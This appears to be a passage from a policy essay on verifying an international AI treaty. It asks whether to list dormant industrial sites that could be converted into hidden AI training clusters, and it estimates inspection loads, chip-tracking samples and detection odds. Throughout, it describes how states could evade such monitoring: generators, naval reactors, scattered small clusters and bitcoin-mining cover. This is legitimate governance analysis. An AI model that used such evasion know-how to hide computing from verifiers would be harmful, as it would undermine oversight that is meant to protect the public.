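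The EIA proposed that national survey on 27 November 2026. It would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, about 1,400 respondents, starting in 2027. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the notice leaves open whether answering will be compulsory, and the agency would publish only combined figures. Each survey would collect data for the previous year, so a data center that opened in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey, and a developer could convert several mines before then.

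The survey would also miss most dormant sites. It defines a data center as a building, or a marked-off part of one, that houses computing equipment, together with its power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It is unclear whether an emptied AI hall would count, but a smelter would not. According to the same report, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would add computing loads to the EIA's regular survey of utilities, and FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads.

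That register is the closest to what a list would need, because utilities fill it in and it starts from the size of the load. It could be extended to cover customers who have stopped using power but still have the right to draw 50 megawatts. Other proposals would improve the records on working sites. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) proposes mandatory reports that separate electricity for training AI models from electricity for running them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* lists better tracking of existing and proposed mines as one option for the federal government.

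### A list of 200 sites

Suppose the parties list 200 sites between them. Twenty are emptied AI data centers with their cooling in place, 100 have a usable hall and a live substation, and 80 would take about a year to convert. Inspectors visit the first group every three months, the second every year and the third every two years. They also make 60 random visits.

The first group has sealed meters and cameras. The other two rely largely on images taken at the intervals derived above, about 24 a year for each of the 100 sites and between six and seven for each of the 80, or roughly 2,950 in all. If 1 percent of the images show something that needs a visit, and each meter or camera system in the first group prompts one visit a year, inspectors would make about 50 follow-up visits a year. Twenty sites join the list each year and 20 leave it.

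| Reason for the visit | Calculation | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, emptied AI data centers | 20 × 4 | 80 |
| Scheduled, usable hall and live substation | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Scheduled, slower sites | 80 × ½ | 40 |
| Random | Drawn from all 200 | 60 |
| Follow-up after a remote check | 30 + 20 | 50 |
| Sites joining or leaving | 20 + 20 | 40 |
| Total | | 370 |

If each visit took two inspectors three days, including travel, 370 visits would take 2,220 inspector-days. Ten full-time inspectors could do that if each spent about 220 days a year on visits. The first year would need about 40 more visits, because inspectors would have to see all 80 slower sites once to establish what was there.

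Images would cost about $3 million a year at $1,000 each, which is within the Federation's range. If an analyst spent an hour on each image, two people could examine nearly all of them. The EIA estimates that each response to its data center survey takes about 8.7 hours, at $95 an hour, which is a fair guide to the burden on owners. At that rate, 200 annual declarations would take 1,740 hours and cost about $165,000.

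The false alarm rate is the least certain of these figures, because old industrial sites are seldom completely inactive. Scrap dealers come and go, utilities replace equipment, and neighbors rent the yard for storage. If 5 percent of the images led to a visit instead of 1 percent, the total would rise from 370 visits to nearly 490, and the inspectorate would need three or four more inspectors.

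## Reasons for and against listing dormant sites

No one appears to have published a proposal for a declared list of dormant sites with large power connections. The smelter inspections that Scher and colleagues suggest come closest. These would be under way by about the tenth day of the agreement, but only at sites with high power use, so inspectors would skip idle smelters.

Idle sites have also attracted interest as places to build. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends planning AI data centers around places where developers can build quickly, including coal plants that are about to retire. A government that took this advice would need an inventory of such places anyway, and showing it to another government would then be a fairly small step. Anyone considering a list for verification has to borrow arguments from research on chips and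 working data centers.

### What a list would add

The main benefit of listing dormant sites is time to react calmly. Baker and colleagues list a verifier's possible responses to ambiguous evidence, in rising order of severity: ask for an explanation, investigate the site, ask for more access than usual, demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters, and impose partial penalties. The first two are the least likely to cause a crisis, but they can take weeks. A verifier who learned of a converted smelter only after its chips were running, with hours or days left before a violation, would have to skip them.

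A list also keeps the number of false alarms manageable. Suppose a remote check flags 70 percent of conversions and 1 percent of other sites. If someone is converting one of 200 listed sites, a round of checks will produce on average 0.7 true alarms and about two false ones. Applied to 100,000 industrial buildings, the same check would produce about 1,000 false alarms for the same 0.7 true ones.

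The duty to declare would matter most when a state was caught changing a site without declaring the change. If a satellite image shows chillers arriving at a smelter that the state has reported as idle, the state has broken a reporting rule, whatever the chillers are for. Without the rule, installing them would not in itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier may never see a violation directly because the other side refuses to cooperate. They suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, or presume that it conceals one, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement without anyone having seen inside the sites.

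The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. A presumption that strong would be unfair for a dormant site. A late form is a good reason to visit the site, but it is weak evidence of a secret training run and so a poor reason for sanctions.

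Finally, a list would make cover stories harder to sustain. A state caught rewiring a smelter could claim that it was making batteries or mining bitcoin. If the owner had to declare its plans before starting work, inspectors could compare the work with those plans.

Bitcoin mining is the most plausible cover for AI computing, because a mine is also a hall full of computers, but it is the easiest to test. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can check the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near-certainty. A modern mining machine uses roughly 20 joules per trillion calculations, so a 100-megawatt mine should perform about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second. If the owner diverted a tenth of the power to AI chips, the mine's output would fall by about a tenth. The owner could blame old machines for the shortfall, so inspectors would also need to know which machines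 were there.

### Sites that will never hold an AI chip

Most owners of dormant sites have no interest in AI, so most alarms would be false. If there is a 5 percent chance that anyone is converting any of the 200 sites, a round of checks would produce an average of 0.035 true alarms and about two false ones, which means fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real.

That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a telephone call and perhaps a half-day visit. The IAEA also spends time on closed plants that nobody will ever restart. It becomes unacceptable if each alarm leads to a public accusation, or if negotiators set the threshold so low that the list has tens of thousands of entries.

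A more serious problem is that each government draws up its own list, so it knows exactly which sites other countries are watching. A government that means to cheat will probably use an unlisted site. The benefit of listing then depends on how much worse the next-best site is, and xAI's factory in Memphis showed that such a site may be hardly any slower to bring into use.

Baker and colleagues argue that a measure can be useful even if an evader can get around it, because doing so may expose the evader to other measures. In their example, a state builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites and then has to hire one of the few companies with the relevant experience, whose staff might report the project. They expect more ordinary hiding places to involve extra costs and accomplices too. An evader who avoids existing large power connections needs either a new power line, which would take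 years, or its own generators.

### Power generated on site

The obvious way to get around a list of grid connections is to use generators. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that an evader can produce electricity off the grid, and that policies encouraging developers to bring their own generation may make this look normal. A row of gas turbines beside a large building was once a fairly good sign of unusual activity, but it will become a weaker one as more projects copy xAI's and Homer City's methods.

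A military could also get power from naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 American ones, each able to supply from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a training run split among several places, though it would be hard.

Generating power on site makes a large data center easier to see. At 38 percent efficiency, generators burn 263 megawatts' worth of fuel to supply 100 megawatts of electricity, and nearly all of that energy leaves the site as heat. A grid-powered data center of the same size would give off only 100 megawatts. Without a gas pipeline, a 100-megawatt site would also need about 630,000 liters of diesel a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks. A 10-megawatt site could run 7,700 H100s with only two trucks a day, which few people would notice.

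The objection therefore applies mainly to sites of around 10 megawatts, where a list is already weakest. For larger sites, a state could address it by monitoring generators as well as grid connections. It could require suppliers to report large deliveries of turbines, and a retired gas plant that keeps its pipeline would belong on the list even if it had no right to draw power from the grid.

### Owners' secrets and the risk of attack

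The paperwork for each site would take about a day a year. Many owners would object more to the disclosure. Riot has not named its larger tenant at Rockdale, and Alcoa has not named the buyer for Massena East. If owners had to declare pending sales and leases, foreign officials would see such information while the parties were still negotiating.

Inspectors need to know how many megawatts a project will use and when work will start. They do not normally need the tenant's name, so the national authority could hold it and disclose it only if inspectors had a specific reason to ask. Governments have already imposed treaty duties on private firms. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

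Military sites are harder to list because a state may believe that showing its compliance will make it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, calls this tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The problem is much greater for a disused naval base with a large substation than for a closed appliance factory. Yet such bases would be natural places to cheat if states could leave them off the list. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with sensitive data centers by allowing more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. At an idle base, that could mean a sealed meter at the substation and no visits indoors.

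Baker and colleagues consider whether an adversary could use declarations of who owns AI computing to choose military targets. They point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The 1991 START I treaty came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. Harack and colleagues add that states can already broadly track each other's investments in computing and power on their own. A list would therefore be less risky than its critics fear, but also less informative to the other side.

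An idle site is also a poor target because destroying it interrupts nobody's work, unless its substation still serves the neighbors. Replacing that substation's transformers could take years. The parties could reduce the risk of an attack by keeping the list confidential and giving capacity only in broad ranges.

### Small and scattered clusters

Small clusters escape the list, and there is no good reply to this objection. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, the rules have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for data centers may work if a violation requires more than about 50,000 AI chips in one place. That many H100s would need about 65 megawatts.

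How useful a list of dormant sites would be depends on what an agreement forbids. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, or quadrupled every year. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a frontier run of the same length needs about 2.5 times as much power each year (4 ÷ 1.6). A state racing at the frontier would soon need sites too large to hide among ordinary businesses. But a list of large connections would probably miss a state that only wants to cross a fixed threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because it could use smaller sites.

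### What the alternatives catch and miss

Four other measures would do some of the same work.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Diversion to any site, whatever its power source | Chips already smuggled or lost, and chips from secret factories |
| Notice when conversion begins | Open conversions of any building | Secret conversions, until other evidence reveals them |
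| Challenge inspections | Any suspect site, listed or not | Sites nobody suspects, or whose government can block the visit |
| Listing only former AI data centers | Refilling of the sites that need the least work | Smelters, mines, power plants and new buildings |
| Listing all large dormant sites | Conversions that use an existing large connection | Small clusters, new connections and power generated on site |

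Chip tracking has the widest reach. The United Nations paper gives two of the usual reasons, that frontier AI requires computing hardware and that this hardware is physical and bulky enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version that states could begin with today's technology. Owners register their chips, inspectors check a random sample in person, and cameras watch for removals. A more advanced version would verify each chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. They think this version would take at least two years to develop, because an evader who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

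Random samples work well against large diversions. If a state has removed a fraction f of its declared chips, the number that inspectors must ask to see for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f).

Checking chips' serial numbers for a few days would reveal more than photographing smelter roofs for years. Filling a 100-megawatt site takes 77,000 H100s. If those came from a declared stock of a million, inspectors would need to ask for only 38 chips by serial number to have a good chance of finding one missing. They would need to ask for 388 to detect a 10-megawatt site with 7,700 chips, and about 3,000 to detect a cluster of 1,000 chips. These figures assume that the owner cannot pass off one chip as another.

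The method doesn't work for chips that were never in the register. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone gathered even 100,000 of those chips in one place, they could pass Scher and colleagues' ban threshold in about three hours. Baker and colleagues also consider existing chips hard to track, though they think inspectors could perhaps later establish the location and owner of many of them. A list of dormant sites would be most useful while many chips were still missing.

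Requiring notice only when conversion begins would burden far fewer owners and would also cover unlisted buildings like the Memphis factory. The notice could come from the developer, the utility or the office that issues building permits, so hiding a project would require several false or missing records. But a state that converts a site in secret will not send the notice, and inspectors will have no earlier description to compare the site with.

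Challenge inspections could reach any building, but the draft by Scher and colleagues makes them difficult to use. Any party may request one, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. If the draft's council approves an inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave.

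The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. The images in the 200-site example would lead to about 30 follow-up visits a year, or 15 for each country if two countries shared the sites equally. Using challenge inspections for those visits would take up three-quarters of the limit. Routine questions need routine visits, which a list would allow. Challenge inspections also depend on someone already having a suspicion. Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement partly because well-hidden data centers with strong security would be hard to find this way.

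Listing only former AI data centers has a good precedent. The 1987 treaty that banned most American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated sites that had once produced them. Both countries accepted that a site's history justified watching it for a limited time. But such a list would not cover mines and smelters, which probably make up most of the idle capacity today.

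### Under a ban on large training runs

A restart matters most under a ban, because a large converted site could violate the ban within hours. This doesn't mean that dormant sites pose the greatest danger.

A government that decided to break the ban openly would already have chips in its declared data centers. It could expel the inspectors and start training there the same day, without needing a smelter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist leaves little time to respond. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They still prefer to keep the chips and limit the danger in other ways. Their draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production to prevent anyone from building up enough spare capacity for a sudden breakout. They also mention switches that would let the United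 States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These measures limit a capacity before anyone has misused it, but they apply to chips and chip factories, not to power connections.

Dormant sites matter more for a secret violation with chips that tracking has missed. Suppose chip tracking fails to detect a secret project with probability m, the project uses a listed site with probability u, and checks on that site detect it with probability d. If those checks are independent of the chip tracking, the chance that the project escapes both is

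m × (1 − u × d).

If m is 10 percent, u is 30 percent and d is 90 percent, a list reduces the chance of escape from 10 percent to 7.3 percent. If the evader knows the list and avoids it, so that u falls to 5 percent, the chance is about 9.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why improving the checks would help less than one might expect, because the evader chooses whether to use a listed site. For example, a state with 100,000 smuggled H100s, which need about 130 megawatts, could put them in a single old smelter or in 14 buildings that each draw less than 10 megawatts.

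Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Driving an evader away from the best sites would have a much smaller effect. They accept that weaker measures can help in combination, but a list of smelters and mines could probably be worth including among those measures only under a ban.

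Even there, negotiators would do better to start with chip tracking, a list of former AI data centers and a duty to give notice of any large conversion. They should also make challenge inspections harder to veto. They could widen the list if a large share of the world's chips remained unaccounted for. Inspectors could drop most of it once they had found those chips or the chips had become too old to matter.

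### Under a reporting agreement

Some possible agreements would only require countries or companies to report what they are doing. In one stage of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China would tell each other before training or releasing major models above agreed thresholds. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes another example, in which developers would report AI systems during and after training and lodge a cryptographic commitment to each saved version with an independent body. The commitment is a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal the model but lets someone check later that the developer has not substituted a different one.

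Under rules like these, filling a smelter with chips is lawful, and the only possible breach is failing to report what the chips do. If that happened, other governments would lose information, but they could often recover it later, so a few months' warning is worth much less than under a ban. It would be enough to require notice when a conversion begins and then list the site in a register of working data centers. Scher and Thiergart think focusing on data centers may be enough where the parties are not very adversarial.

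A verifier could check compliance with some reporting rules without looking for hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must run the AI model it claims to run, which a verifier can test by checking the company's declarations for accuracy. A rule that developers must report every large model is more demanding, because a developer could train an unreported one in a hidden data center. But where training is legal, a developer who wants to keep a model secret can usually do it more cheaply by leaving the model out of a report on a known data center than by secretly equipping an old smelter.

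The best reason to exchange a confidential list early, under a reporting agreement, is that it would give inspectors a more reliable baseline if they were ever sent to verify a later ban. Electricity records are more trustworthy if companies compiled them before anyone had a reason to falsify them.
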